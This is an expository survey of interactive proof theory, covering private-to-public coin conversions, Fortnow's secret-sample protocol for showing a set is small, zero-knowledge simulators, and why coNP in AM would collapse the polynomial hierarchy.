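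Different messages can have sets of very different sizes, so the prover sorts them into groups. Group i contains the messages for which A(α) has at least 2ⁱ but fewer than 2ⁱ⁺¹ elements. There are ℓ + 1 groups, so for a true claim the heaviest one accounts for at least 2^ℓ/(ℓ + 1) coin strings. The parties then proceed as follows:

1. The prover sends the number i of the heaviest group.
2. The parties run the lower-bound protocol on the set of messages with at least 2ⁱ coin strings each. The claimed size is K₁ = 2^ℓ/((ℓ + 1) × 2ⁱ⁺¹). The prover returns a message α that hashes to the target, together with its reply β.
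3. The parties run the lower-bound protocol again, on A(α, β), with claimed size K₂ = 2ⁱ. The prover returns a coin string ρ that hashes to the new target.
4. The verifier accepts if ρ would have made it send α and accept β.

The verifier cannot test directly whether α has enough coin strings, so the second run certifies this. The prover supplies i because the verifier cannot count; Sudan and Oshman also have the prover supply i. Lying about i does not help the prover, because K₁ × K₂ equals 2^ℓ/(2(ℓ + 1)) for every i. A prover that claims fewer coin strings per message must show that there are more messages, and vice versa. Both claims are lower bounds, so the verifier never needs an upper bound.

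For example, suppose the original verifier tosses 100 coins, and the protocol has completeness 1 and soundness 1/2. Running 40 copies in parallel gives ℓ = 4,000 and s = 2⁻⁴⁰. If the claim is false, the total number of accepting coin strings falls short of K₁ × K₂ by a factor of at least 2⁴⁰/8,002, or about 137 million, whose square root is about 11,700. At most K₁/11,700 messages can have K₂/11,700 or more coin strings, since otherwise the total would be too large. A cheating prover must either land on one of these rare messages or find ρ in a set at least 11,700 times smaller than K₂.

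The verifier can choose the target lengths so that, in a set of exactly the claimed size, between 64 and 128 elements hash to the target on average. The union bound then gives a cheating prover a chance of at most 128/11,700 in each run, or 2.2% in total. By Chebyshev's inequality, an honest prover fails with probability below 1/64 in each run, or 3.2% in total. (If a claimed size is below 64, the verifier drops the target and accepts any element of the set. A set 11,700 times too small is then empty.)

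The new protocol has five messages in three rounds, while the original had one round. The original hid the verifier's coins from the prover. In the new protocol, the verifier tosses the coins for its second hash function only after receiving β, so the prover has to send β before it can know them.

### Longer conversations

When the protocol has more rounds, the parties repeat the search for a message. Leshkowitz (2017), in *On Round Complexity and Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, describes the process as a claim that shrinks from round to round. The prover first claims that some number of coin strings lead to acceptance. It states how many messages each group contains, and the verifier checks that these figures add up to the claim and picks the heaviest group. The parties use the lower-bound protocol to draw a message from that group, and the prover replies. The next round starts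 from the remaining claim that at least 2ⁱ accepting coin strings fit the conversation so far. At the end, the prover must produce a coin string that fits the whole conversation.

A cheating prover can inflate the total by a factor of about ℓ in every round. Even if all the accepting coin strings belong to one group, the prover can claim almost as many for each of the others, and the verifier never discovers this because it examines only the heaviest group. With r rounds, the original protocol therefore needs a gap of order ℓʳ between the numbers of accepting coin strings for true and false claims. Running copies of the protocol in parallel provides this gap, because the gap grows exponentially with the number of copies while ℓ grows only linearly. Ignoring constant factors, a 10-round protocol with 100 coins and soundness 1/2 needs about 140 copies.

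In 2016, Oded Goldreich and Leshkowitz reduced this loss to a constant factor per round, however many coins the verifier tosses. Their verifier picks a group at random, with probability proportional to the number of coin strings the prover claims for it. A prover that overstates this number makes the verifier more likely to pick that group, and then has to find messages that don't exist. Goldreich and Leshkowitz also show that this method cannot avoid a constant loss.

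Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, turn an idea of Joe Kilian's into a conversion that need not lose any soundness, though it takes many more rounds. The parties write out a transcript of the original conversation, ending with the verifier's coins. The prover writes its own replies. For each bit of the verifier's messages, the prover states how many coin strings are consistent with the bit being 0 and how many with it being 1. The verifier checks that the two numbers add up to the previous claim and picks the bit at random, with probabilities proportional to them. A complete transcript is consistent with only one coin string, so the final claim must be 1.

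Suppose there are four coin strings and only one leads to acceptance, but the prover claims that all four do. Say the accepting string starts with 0, and the prover assigns x of the four strings to 0. The verifier picks 0 with probability x/4. The prover must then assign exactly 1 of those x to the accepting string, which the verifier picks with probability 1/x. The overall chance of acceptance is x/4 × 1/x = 1/4, as in the original protocol, so the choice of x doesn't help the prover.

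According to Sudan and Oshman, Kilian's method takes a number of rounds proportional to n log n for graphs with n vertices. Leshkowitz reduces the number of rounds by letting the prover offer longer continuations of the transcript. For inputs of length n, the number of rounds is at most proportional to ℓ/log n, and the total number of coins grows only by a constant factor.

Researchers have used the theorem mainly to extend results from public-coin proofs to all interactive proofs. Leshkowitz lists three: halving the number of rounds, making completeness perfect, and turning any interactive proof into a zero-knowledge one, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. The last result assumes that one-way functions, described below, exist. Nobody knows how to prove any of the three directly for private coins.

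### What both parties have to know

The theorem applies to verifiers whose only secrets are their coin tosses, so both parties know the input and the verifier's full program. The honest prover needs this knowledge to work out which coin strings lead to which message, and the verifier needs it in the last step to run its program on a coin string that the prover has found. The theorem does not cover a verifier with other private information, such as a secret sample that it could not have generated from its own coins.

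The theorem also does not guarantee that the same prover can carry out the new protocol. In the original proof of non-isomorphism, the prover only has to recognise which graph H is a copy of, and Babai's 2015 algorithm does that fairly quickly. The public-coin prover has to search an enormous set of relabelled copies for one that hashes to a given target. Arnon and Rothblum note that the prover needs exponential time in a straightforward implementation of Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion.

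### When an efficient prover stays efficient

In *On Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity*, Vadhan (2000) proves that no general conversion can avoid the problem if it uses the original prover and verifier as black boxes, running them without examining how they work. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly invert on random inputs. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

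Vadhan's result is limited because it also assumes that the new prover and verifier cannot look at the input itself. Hada's *A Note on Transformations of Interactive Proofs that Preserve the Prover's Complexity* (2004) obtains a similar result without this restriction, but only under a non-standard assumption. The evidence against a general conversion is therefore strong for black-box methods and weaker for methods that analyse the particular problem.

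Arnon and Rothblum, who first posted their paper in 2019, study proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster, ideally in time close to the length of the input. Soundness must still hold against provers with unlimited resources. The verifier could solve the problem itself in polynomial time, but then the proof would save it no time. Arnon and Rothblum show that Vadhan's obstacle remains in this setting. If one-way functions exist, no black-box conversion keeps all such provers efficient.

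They also prove a near converse. If a certain weaker kind of one-way function does not exist, every proof of this type with low enough soundness error has a public-coin version with an efficient prover and only a constant number of extra rounds. This holds because the prover's hard task is to invert a function. Given a hash function h and a target y, it must find coins ρ such that the verifier's message V(ρ) hashes to y, which means inverting the function that maps (h, ρ) to (h, h(V(ρ))).

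Arnon and Rothblum need an inverter that returns a random solution. If the prover always returned the alphabetically first ρ, some messages would turn up far too often, and the inverter might fail on them when the prover next looks for coins that produce the chosen message. They also pick groups of messages in proportion to their weight, because always picking the heaviest would distort the distribution too.

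Few cryptographers think that one-way functions don't exist, so the general result is of little practical use. But it also shows that converting an individual protocol keeps the prover efficient whenever the function derived from that protocol is easy to invert. A second sufficient condition is that the prover can efficiently estimate how many coin strings fit any partial transcript. It can then use the bit-by-bit method, which loses no soundness if the counts are exact.

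Their example of the second condition concerns bipartite graphs, whose vertices can be coloured with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. The verifier may look at only a few places in a huge graph with n vertices. It must accept bipartite graphs and reject graphs that are both far from bipartite and well-mixing. A graph is far from bipartite if at least a fraction ε of its edges would have to change to make it bipartite. It is well-mixing if a random walk from any starting vertex, with a number of steps proportional to log n, reaches any given vertex with probability at least 1/(2n).

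Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson had found a private-coin protocol for this task in 2013. The verifier takes a random walk, staying put at each step with probability 1/2. It tells the prover where the walk started and ended, and asks whether the number of actual moves was odd or even. In a bipartite graph, the colours of the two endpoints determine the answer. In a well-mixing graph that is far from bipartite, both odd and even walks can connect the endpoints, and the prover errs with probability at least proportional to ε.

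In the public-coin version, the verifier announces a random starting vertex, and the prover states how many walks lead from it to each possible endpoint. The verifier picks an endpoint with probability proportional to these numbers, and the prover commits to odd or even. The parties draw the walk only after this commitment. At each step, the prover states how many of the remaining walks pass through each neighbour, and the verifier picks a neighbour with probability proportional to these numbers. Finally, the verifier checks that the walk exists in the graph and that the prover's answer was right.

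The number of coins is proportional to log n, so the number of coin strings is polynomial in n and the prover can count them by listing them all. But listing is infeasible in practice for a graph with a million vertices, three neighbours per vertex and walks of 500 steps, because each starting vertex has 6⁵⁰⁰ coin strings. The prover can instead count walks one step at a time, adding up the counts of neighbouring vertices, which takes a few billion additions.

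Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion also keeps the prover efficient when there are so few coins, but it loses too much soundness here. The original protocol catches a false claim only with probability proportional to ε, so the verifier would have to repeat it before the conversion. More than a constant number of repetitions would make the number of coin strings grow faster than any polynomial. Arnon and Rothblum can convert first and repeat afterwards. Their protocol is the first public-coin proof with an efficient prover for this problem that works for every ε, not only for values close to 1.

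## A secret sample proves that a set is small, 1987

In the private-coin proof that two graphs are not isomorphic, the prover must say which graph a scrambled copy came from. This is also a proof that a set is small. In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson run this test m times in parallel. The verifier tosses m coins, uses each one to pick G₁ or G₂, and sends m scrambled copies. If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can only guess, and it gets all m coins right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is less than one in a million for m = 20.

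Let S be the set of coin strings that could have led to the m graphs the verifier sent. S has one element if G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, and 2ᵐ if they are. The verifier holds a random element of S, the coin string it tossed. The prover names this string to show that S has only one element. Lance Fortnow's 1987 protocol extends this idea to sets of any size. As far as Fortnow knew, it was the first interactive protocol for showing that a set is small.

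### A hint of the right length

If S has 1,000 elements, even an honest prover guesses the verifier's element only once in 1,000 attempts on average. The prover needs a hint that lets it identify the element among 1,000 candidates but not among a million. In Fortnow's protocol, the hint is a hash value.

The prover claims that a set S of N-bit strings is small. The verifier holds a uniformly random element s of S that the prover does not know.

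1. The verifier draws a random b × N matrix F of bits and sends F together with the b-bit string f(s) = Fs, computed modulo 2.
2. The prover replies with an element of S that has this hash value.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply is s.

The hash function needs no random shift v, because only collisions matter here and v cancels when two elements collide. The verifier only compares the reply with s and never tests whether anything belongs to S, so the protocol works even for sets that the verifier cannot recognise.

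Fortnow proves two bounds, for any d greater than 7:

- If |S| ≤ 2ᵇ/d, the verifier accepts an honest prover with probability at least 1 − 1/d.
- If |S| > 8d × 2ᵇ, the verifier accepts any prover with probability at most 1/d.

Both proofs count A, the number of elements of S other than s that have the same hash value as s. Each of the |S| − 1 other elements collides with s with probability 2⁻ᵇ, so the average of A is μ = (|S| − 1)/2ᵇ.

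For a small set, μ is below 1/d. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average μ reaches 1 with probability at most μ. So with probability at least 1 − 1/d no other element collides with s, and the prover can identify s by searching S.

For a large set, μ is at least 8d. The A + 1 elements that fit the hint are all equally likely from the prover's point of view, so its reply is right with probability 1/(A + 1). It remains to show that A is rarely small. An element x collides with s exactly when F sends x + s to zero. For two different elements x and y, the strings x + s and y + s are different and nonzero, and a random matrix sends two such strings to independent images. The collisions are therefore pairwise independent, and the variance of A is below μ. By Chebyshev's inequality, A falls below μ/4 with probability at most

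μ/(3μ/4)² = 16/(9μ) ≤ 2/(9d).

Otherwise A is at least 2d, and the prover's reply is right with probability below 1/(2d). The two probabilities add up to less than 1/d.

If d = 8 and b = 13, there are 8,192 hash values. The verifier accepts a set of up to 1,024 elements and rejects a set of more than 524,288, each with probability at least 7/8. In the larger set, at least 64 other elements on average share the hash value of s. The two sizes differ by a factor of 512.

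### A simpler count and a smaller gap

Much of this gap comes from the proof. In *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds*, Aiello and Håstad again use Chebyshev's inequality and lower the bound on a cheating prover's success to about 5.24 × 2ᵇ/(|S| − 1). Counting the prover's possible replies gives a better bound with less work.

For a fixed hash function, the prover's strategy is a table with one reply for each of the 2ᵇ hash values. Each reply is right for only one s, so the table is right for at most 2ᵇ of the |S| elements. Since s is uniform, any prover succeeds with probability at most 2ᵇ/|S|. With b = 13, this bound is already 1/8 for a set of 65,536 elements, so the gap is 64 rather than 512.

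This count uses no property of the hash function. As in the set lower-bound protocol, only the honest prover needs a good one.

The honest prover also does a little better than Fortnow's bound if it guesses whenever several elements fit. For a fixed hash function, it guesses correctly for one element per hash value in use, so the number of elements it gets wrong is at most the number of colliding pairs. There are |S|(|S| − 1)/2 pairs, and each collides with probability 2⁻ᵇ. The prover therefore fails with probability at most (|S| − 1)/(2 × 2ᵇ), half the earlier figure.

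Taking products of the set lets the verifier distinguish sizes that are even closer together. A list of t independent secret samples from S is a secret sample from Sᵗ. Suppose the prover claims that S has at most 2³⁰ elements, and the verifier wants to reject if it has 2³¹ or more. With 15 samples, the sets to distinguish have 2⁴⁵⁰ and 2⁴⁶⁵ elements. A 457-bit hash value then limits the chance that an honest prover fails, and the chance that a cheating prover succeeds, to 1/256 each.

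No real computer could search 2⁴⁵⁰ lists, so the verifier can instead use pairs of samples and a 60-bit hash value. In each round the prover can then tabulate how every possible first element contributes to the hash value and look up the matching second element, which takes about two billion steps. An honest prover succeeds in more than half of the rounds on average, and a cheating one in at most a quarter. By Hoeffding's bound, 148 rounds reduce the chance of error to 1%.

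These 148 rounds use 296 secret samples. A verifier without a prover could use the samples to look for repeats, but it would need several hundred thousand of them to tell 2³⁰ elements from 2³¹ with the same reliability. For a set of 2¹⁰⁰ elements it would need more than 2⁵⁰, while the number of samples for the protocol would still be 296. (The prover's search would of course become infeasible again.)

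### What the sample has to be

The bound 2ᵇ/|S| depends on three properties of the sample: the prover knows only that it lies in S, every element of S was equally likely to be chosen, and the verifier has not used it before. Aiello and Håstad call the first property crucial.

The protocol depends on keeping s secret, because a prover that knows s can send it back and make the verifier accept a set of any size. If the prover learns only k bits of information about s, its table of replies can have up to 2ᵇ⁺ᵏ entries. Its chance of success can then rise to 2ᵇ⁺ᵏ/|S|, so each leaked bit can double it. With b = 13 and a set of 2³⁰ elements, the chance is 1/131,072 without a leak, and can rise to 1/128 after a leak of 10 bits and to 1 after a leak of 17. If each element is 40 bits long, a prover that learns less than half of s can therefore defeat the protocol.

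The prover therefore cannot supply the sample. Secretly picking one entry from a long list that the prover supplies doesn't help either, because the prover can leave most of S off the list.

**Uniformity.** Suppose that S has 2³⁰ elements, but the verifier's sampler returns one of the same 1,000 elements 95% of the time. The prover ignores the rest of S and looks for one of these 1,000 with the right hash value. With b = 13, another of the 1,000 collides with s with probability at most 999/8,192, or about 12%, so the prover succeeds at least 82% of the time. The verifier would usually accept the claim that S has about 1,000 elements, when it has about a billion.

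Even with a biased sampler, if a prover succeeds with probability α, then for some hash function the sampler picks an element from the prover's table of at most 2ᵇ replies with probability at least α. The verifier therefore learns that a small number of elements accounts for most of the samples, but nothing about how many other elements there are. This hardly matters if the bias is mild. When no element is more than twice as likely as under uniform sampling, the bound on the prover's success probability only doubles, to 2 × 2ᵇ/|S|.

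Only soundness requires a uniform sample. When the claim is true and the prover is honest, the calculation with Markov's inequality holds for each s, so it also holds for any distribution over S.

The verifier needs a new sample for every round. Suppose it hashes the same sample s with two random matrices at once, each with 13 rows. The prover can then use the two hash values as a single 26-bit hint and pass both tests with probability at least 7/8 for a set of up to 8.4 million elements, although each test alone should accept only sets of up to about 1,000.

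A verifier can meet all three conditions when it generates the problem itself. In the graph test, for example, it chooses the coin string first and derives the scrambled graphs from it. It usually can't meet them when someone else gives it a formula and claims that the formula has few solutions. In *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness*, Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues (2006) write that the need for a secret element "severely limits" the use of Fortnow's protocol and causes all the technical difficulties in their own work.

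Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) face the same limit in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*. They need to know which oracle queries a randomised algorithm produces unusually often. The set lower-bound protocol can show that many of the algorithm's coin strings lead to a given query, but they know of no good protocol for showing that few do. They settle for a statistical statement about queries that the verifier generates itself and for which it knows a secret coin string. Other private-coin tests use secret samples without hashing them, for example by hiding them among random decoys, as in *Coherence in Property Testing* (2024).

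### Comparing two sets

Fortnow combines the two protocols to show that one set, S₁, is much larger than another, S₂. The verifier needs a membership test for S₁ and a secret sample from S₂. It doesn't need to know either set's size.

The prover announces a number m, which should be about log₂|S₁|. The parties then run the lower-bound protocol on S₁ and the upper-bound protocol on S₂, with hash lengths that depend on m. For example, they might hash S₁ to m − 10 bits and S₂ to m − 30 bits.

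Suppose S₁ has 2⁶⁰ elements and S₂ has 2²⁰. The honest prover announces m = 60. On average 1,024 elements of S₁ hash to the 50-bit target, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that the prover finds none is below 1/1,024. The probability that another element of S₂ has the same 30-bit hash value as the secret sample is also below 1/1,024. The prover therefore fails less than 0.2% of the time.

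Now suppose that both sets have 2⁶⁰ elements. The prover can announce a large m to get a long hint about the secret sample, but this also makes the targets for S₁ longer and harder to hit. It succeeds on S₁ with probability at most 2⁷⁰⁻ᵐ and on S₂ with probability at most 2ᵐ⁻⁹⁰. The two runs use independent coins, so it succeeds in both with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, whatever m it announces. (If one of the bounds exceeds 1 and so says nothing, the other is below 2⁻²⁰ by itself.)

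In Fortnow's version, the verifier almost always accepts if S₁ is at least 2⁴ⁿ⁺¹ times as large as S₂, and almost always rejects if the ratio is at most 2ⁿ⁻⁴. Both error probabilities shrink exponentially as n grows. The gap between these thresholds is enormous, but Fortnow uses the test only on sets whose ratio he can make as large as he likes by repeating another protocol.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and their simulators

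Fortnow designed the comparison protocol to study zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined this condition precisely using a simulator, an efficient program that produces imitation conversations, including the verifier's coin tosses, without talking to the prover. If the simulator's output looks like a real conversation whenever the claim is true, the verifier could have produced the conversation alone and so has learned nothing else from the prover.

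The definition of zero knowledge comes in three strengths. In a perfect zero-knowledge proof, the imitation conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones. In a statistical one, the two distributions may differ by an amount that shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the input length. In a computational one, they may differ greatly, as long as no efficient program can tell them apart.

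Goldreich and colleagues give a perfect zero-knowledge proof that two graphs G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic:

1. The prover relabels G₁ at random and sends the result H.
2. The verifier picks i = 1 or 2 by coin toss and sends it.
3. The prover sends a relabelling that turns Gᵢ into H.

If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can always answer. If they are not, H is isomorphic to at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. The verifier sees only a random relabelling of one of the graphs, not the isomorphism between them.

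The simulator reverses the order by first picking i and a random relabelling π, then computing H = π(Gᵢ). It outputs the conversation H, i, π. For isomorphic graphs, this output has exactly the same distribution as a real conversation.

A dishonest verifier might choose i by looking at H, and the full definition requires a simulator for every such verifier. Goldreich and colleagues have the simulator guess i, prepare H to match, and restart the round if the verifier asks for the other graph. When the graphs are isomorphic, H contains no information about the guess, so each round takes two attempts on average. Fortnow's theorem needs a simulator only for the honest verifier.

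The definition puts no condition on the simulator's output when the claim is false. For two graphs that are not isomorphic, the graph isomorphism simulator still produces conversations that the verifier would always accept, which no real prover could do. This is possible because the simulator has the question, i, before it generates H. H is then isomorphic only to Gᵢ, so it determines i.

A prover can use this to show that the graphs are not isomorphic. The new verifier runs the simulator, keeps i secret and sends H, and the prover then names i. This is the non-isomorphism test from the beginning. Fortnow shows that the same construction works for every perfect zero-knowledge proof.

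### Fortnow's theorem

Let L be the set of inputs for which the claim is true, such as all pairs of isomorphic graphs, and suppose L has a perfect zero-knowledge proof. Fortnow proves that the complement of L is in AM, so a short public-coin proof can also show that an input x is *not* in L.

The new verifier runs the simulator on x and gets a conversation and the original verifier's coin string r. If the messages do not follow from r, or the original verifier would reject, the new verifier accepts at once that x is not in L. This almost never happens when x is in L.

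Otherwise it keeps r secret and sends the prover the beginning of the conversation, up to one of the original prover's messages. Two sets of coin strings now matter:

- R₁ contains the coin strings with which the original verifier would have sent the messages it has sent so far.
- R₂ contains the coin strings that the simulator can output together with this beginning, as part of a valid conversation that ends in acceptance.

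R₂ is a subset of R₁. For graph isomorphism with m copies in parallel, the first message consists of m graphs and the original verifier has not sent a message yet, so R₁ contains all 2ᵐ coin strings. R₂ also contains all of them if the input graphs are isomorphic, but only the string that the simulator used if they are not.

The prover uses the comparison protocol to show that R₁ is much larger than R₂. The verifier can test membership in R₁ by running the original verifier's program, and r is the secret sample from R₂. If the two sets are too close in size, the prover asks for the next round of the conversation and tries again there.

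**If x is in L**, the prover's claim is false and the comparison should fail. The simulator reproduces real conversations exactly. In a real conversation, the verifier's coins are uniform over R₁ given what both parties have said so far, and only strings in R₂ can still lead to acceptance. The original verifier therefore accepts with probability at most |R₂|/|R₁| from this point on. But it almost always accepts when x is in L, so conversations rarely begin in a way that makes this ratio small. In the other cases, R₁ is not much larger than R₂, and the comparison protocol rejects the prover's claim.

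If x is not in L, the sample r might be far from uniform, because zero knowledge does not constrain the simulator there. But the prover's claim is then true, and a biased sample cannot hurt an honest prover. Soundness depends on the sample only when x is in L, and there zero knowledge guarantees a suitable one.

If x is not in L, the prover should succeed. Suppose that the simulator mostly produces valid, accepting conversations but R₁ is never more than 2⁴ⁿ⁺¹ times as large as R₂, where n is the length of x. A cheating prover could then fool the original verifier. In each round, it would run the simulator repeatedly until a simulated conversation matched the real one so far, then send the simulated prover's next message. The verifier's coins would stay on a path to acceptance with probability at least 2^(−(4n+1)) per round, so over k rounds the cheating prover would succeed with probability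 at least about 2^(−(4n+1)k).

Fortnow first repeats the original protocol in parallel until its soundness bound is 2^(−6kn), which is smaller than the cheat's success probability. With n = 100 and k = 3, for example, the cheat would succeed with probability around 2⁻¹²⁰³, but the soundness bound is 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. The cheat is therefore impossible, so R₁ must be far larger than R₂ in some round. Parallel repetition might destroy zero knowledge against dishonest verifiers, but an honest verifier's simulator can run many times in parallel.

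The number of messages still depends on when the prover finds a suitable round. To remove this dependence, the verifier runs the simulator k³ times and sends beginnings of different lengths all at once. The prover then picks one for the comparison. The resulting protocol has a fixed number of messages but uses private coins. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion applies to it because the secret r comes from the verifier's own coin tosses. The same proof works for statistical zero knowledge, with slightly different probabilities.

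### Proving that the simulator is honest

Aiello and Håstad prove the companion result that if L has a statistical zero-knowledge proof, even one with very many rounds, then L itself is in AM. Together, the two theorems show that both yes-answers and no-answers to such problems have two-message public-coin proofs.

This second theorem is harder to prove. The prover can show that x is not in L by pointing to just one place where the simulated prover uses coins that a real prover could not see, whereas showing that x is in L requires convincing the verifier that this almost never happens.

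Aiello and Håstad measure the total cheating as the average of log₂(Q(c)/P(c)) over the simulator's conversations c. Here Q(c) is the probability that the simulator outputs c, including the verifier's coins. P(c) is the probability that c results when a real prover, who sees only the messages so far, chooses each reply with the same frequencies as the simulator.

In the perfect case, this average is zero if x is in L, because the simulated prover then does not use the hidden coins. Suppose instead that x is not in L and the simulator always produces accepting conversations. Accepting conversations then have total probability 1 under Q. Under P they have total probability at most ε, the soundness bound of the original proof, because the imitator is a real prover. The average logarithm is therefore at least log₂(1/ε). For m parallel copies of the graph isomorphism proof, ε is 2⁻ᵐ. The average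 is exactly m when the graphs are not isomorphic, because each simulated conversation is 2ᵐ times as likely under Q as under P.

The parties estimate this average from sampled conversations. For each round, the logarithm is calculated from the sizes of sets of simulator coins, such as the set of coins that produce a given beginning of a conversation. The parties need lower bounds on some of these sizes and upper bounds on others. Each upper bound requires a secret sample, which the verifier has because it knows which coins it used to run the simulator.

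The bounds can be off by a factor polynomial in n, which amounts to an error proportional to log n bits per message. Aiello and Håstad repeat the original proof until cheating amounts to an average of cn bits per message, for some constant c. For large n, this exceeds the error, so the verifier can detect the cheating.

Aiello and Håstad can also prove Fortnow's theorem this way, by swapping upper and lower bounds throughout. The resulting protocol is less efficient than Fortnow's.

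### Consequences for NP-complete problems

If an NP-complete problem, such as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, had a perfect or statistical zero-knowledge proof, AM would contain coNP by Fortnow's theorem. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, by the theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos. Such a proof is therefore unlikely to exist, so a statistical zero-knowledge proof for a problem is evidence that the problem is not NP-complete.

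Goldreich and colleagues show that every problem in NP has a computational zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. These proofs hide the satisfying assignment only from verifiers with limited computing power. If one-way functions exist and the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, perfect and statistical zero knowledge are therefore strictly stronger requirements than computational zero knowledge.

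Fortnow's theorem also depends on soundness against provers with unlimited computing power. The cheating prover in its proof may have to rerun the simulator exponentially many times before a conversation matches. A protocol called an argument is sound only against efficient provers, so it does not rule out such a cheating prover. Goldreich and colleagues point out that the theorems of Fortnow and of Aiello and Håstad fail for arguments. Gilles Brassard and others showed that every problem in NP has a perfect zero-knowledge argument if factoring large numbers is infeasible.

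Later work has placed some of these problems in smaller classes. *Perfect Zero Knowledge*, by Dixon, Gayen and colleagues, studies non-interactive proofs, in which both parties see a shared random string and only the prover sends a message. The hardest problem with a perfect zero-knowledge proof of this kind is about the size of a set. The input is a circuit that turns random bits into n + 1 bits. Either the first n output bits are uniform and the last is 1 with probability at least 2/3, or the circuit has at most 2ⁿ/3 different outputs that end in 1.

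Dixon and colleagues distinguish these cases without a prover. Their algorithm draws two outputs and checks whether they agree in the first n bits. They agree with probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ if those bits are uniform, and at least 37/36 times that if the bits are far from uniform. A second test, on the last bit alone, covers small sets whose first n bits are close to uniform. This places the complement in SBP, a class inside AM that requires only a constant ratio between two acceptance probabilities, however small both are. The method is impractical, because for n = 100 the verifier would have to draw more than 2¹⁰⁰ pairs to notice the difference.

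## Why a small set cannot be certified by membership tests alone

A verifier can check that a set is large using only a membership test, but Fortnow's protocol for checking that a set is small also requires the verifier to have a secret sample from the set. Other protocols probably can't avoid this requirement. For sets defined by formulas, an argument from 1987 rules out short protocols without a secret sample, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If the verifier can use the membership test only as a black box, a counting argument also rules out longer protocols, without unproven assumptions.

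### From an unsatisfiable formula to a set with one element

Let φ be a formula in n variables, and let m be any whole number. Let T be the set that contains the all-zero string of 1 + n + m bits and every string made up of a 1, a satisfying assignment of φ and any m bits, in that order. To test whether a string that starts with 1 is in T, the verifier checks whether the next n bits satisfy φ.

If φ has k satisfying assignments, T has 1 + k × 2ᵐ elements. So T has exactly one element if φ is unsatisfiable, and more than 2ᵐ otherwise.

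Now suppose that some protocol with a fixed number of messages could prove that T has at most one element, for every such T, and would reject if T had more than 2ᵐ elements. A prover could then use it to show that φ is unsatisfiable. If the protocol used private coins, Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion would make them public, and Babai and Moran's theorem would reduce the number of messages to two. AM would therefore contain coNP.

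Widening the gap between the two possible sizes doesn't make it easier to prove that a set is small, whereas claims of the form "at least K" are hard only when they have to be nearly exact. For a formula in 40 variables and m = 1,000, the verifier only has to distinguish a set of one element from a set of more than 10³⁰¹, yet a general method for doing so would still put coNP in AM. The difficulty also doesn't depend on the small set having a single element. If we replace the all-zero string with 2³⁰ fixed strings that start with 0, the verifier has to distinguish a set of 2³⁰ elements from one of at least 2³⁰ + 2ᵐ.

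A secret sample from T would solve the problem but make the prover unnecessary. If φ is satisfiable, a random element of T is the all-zero string with probability below 2⁻ᵐ, and every other element of T starts with a 1 and contains a satisfying assignment. One random element is therefore almost always enough to decide whether φ is satisfiable, so for these sets, drawing the sample is as hard as the original question.

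### Why the hierarchy would collapse

Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved that if AM contains coNP, it contains the whole polynomial hierarchy. *Polylogarithmic Round Arthur-Merlin Games and Random-Self-Reducibility* (Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2004) gives a version of the proof that first reduces the error, then changes the order of the messages.

A claim at the second level has the form "there is a y such that R(y, z) holds for every z", where R is easy to check. Once y is fixed, the rest is a coNP claim, so by assumption it has an AM proof. The prover can therefore establish the whole claim in three messages, by sending y, receiving random coins r and sending a reply w. The prover must send y before seeing the coins, because otherwise it could search for a bad y that passes the verifier's check with those particular coins.

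Making the error small enough removes this danger. Suppose y has 100 bits and the AM proof errs with probability at most 1/10. Running 1,000 copies in parallel and taking the majority brings the error for any given y below 2⁻¹⁰². If the claim is false, the prover has 2¹⁰⁰ strings y to choose from, so by the union bound the coins fail for at least one of them with probability at most 1/4. If the claim is true, the right y still works for almost all coins. The verifier can therefore send its coins first and the prover can reply with y and w together, so the second-level claim has an AM proof.

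AM lies in the part of the second level where "for every" comes before "there is". We can adjust any AM proof so that the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover. The claim is then true exactly when, for every coin string, there is a reply that the verifier accepts. So every question of the form "is there a y such that, for every z, …" would also have the form "for every r, is there a w such that …". The two forms would then be equally powerful, so further alternations would add nothing and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

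The converse also holds. Sipser's certificate for a small set was a list of matrices and the claim that no list of colliding elements exists. This is a claim at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If AM contained coNP, it would also contain claims of this form, so every formula with few solutions would have a short proof that it has few. Short proofs of smallness therefore exist for all such formulas if and only if AM contains coNP.

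This leaves a remote possibility that such proofs exist. Ruling it out would be very hard, because a proof that AM does not contain coNP would imply that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP.

### A prover that hides half of the set

The 1987 argument applies even to a verifier that reads and analyses the formula. If the verifier can only submit elements and learn whether they belong to the set, we can prove the impossibility without assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

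Let the universe have N elements. Suppose a protocol accepts sets of at most K elements with probability at least 2/3 when the prover is honest, and accepts sets of 2K or more elements with probability at most 1/3 whatever the prover does. The verifier makes at most q membership queries. It may keep its coins private and exchange any number of messages of any length with the prover.

Let A be a set of K elements, and let D be a random set of K other elements. A cheating prover for A ∪ D behaves as the honest prover would for A. The verifier can notice the difference only by querying an element of D.

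To see how likely that is, imagine running the protocol on A and choosing D afterwards. Each query outside A has a chance of K/(N − K) of landing in D, so by the union bound the chance that any of them does is at most qK/(N − K). In all other cases, the verifier's experience is the same for A as for the combined set, and so is its decision. On average over D, it therefore accepts the combined set with probability at least

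2/3 − qK/(N − K).

Some choice of D does at least as well as the average. Soundness requires this probability to be at most 1/3, so

q ≥ (N − K)/(3K).

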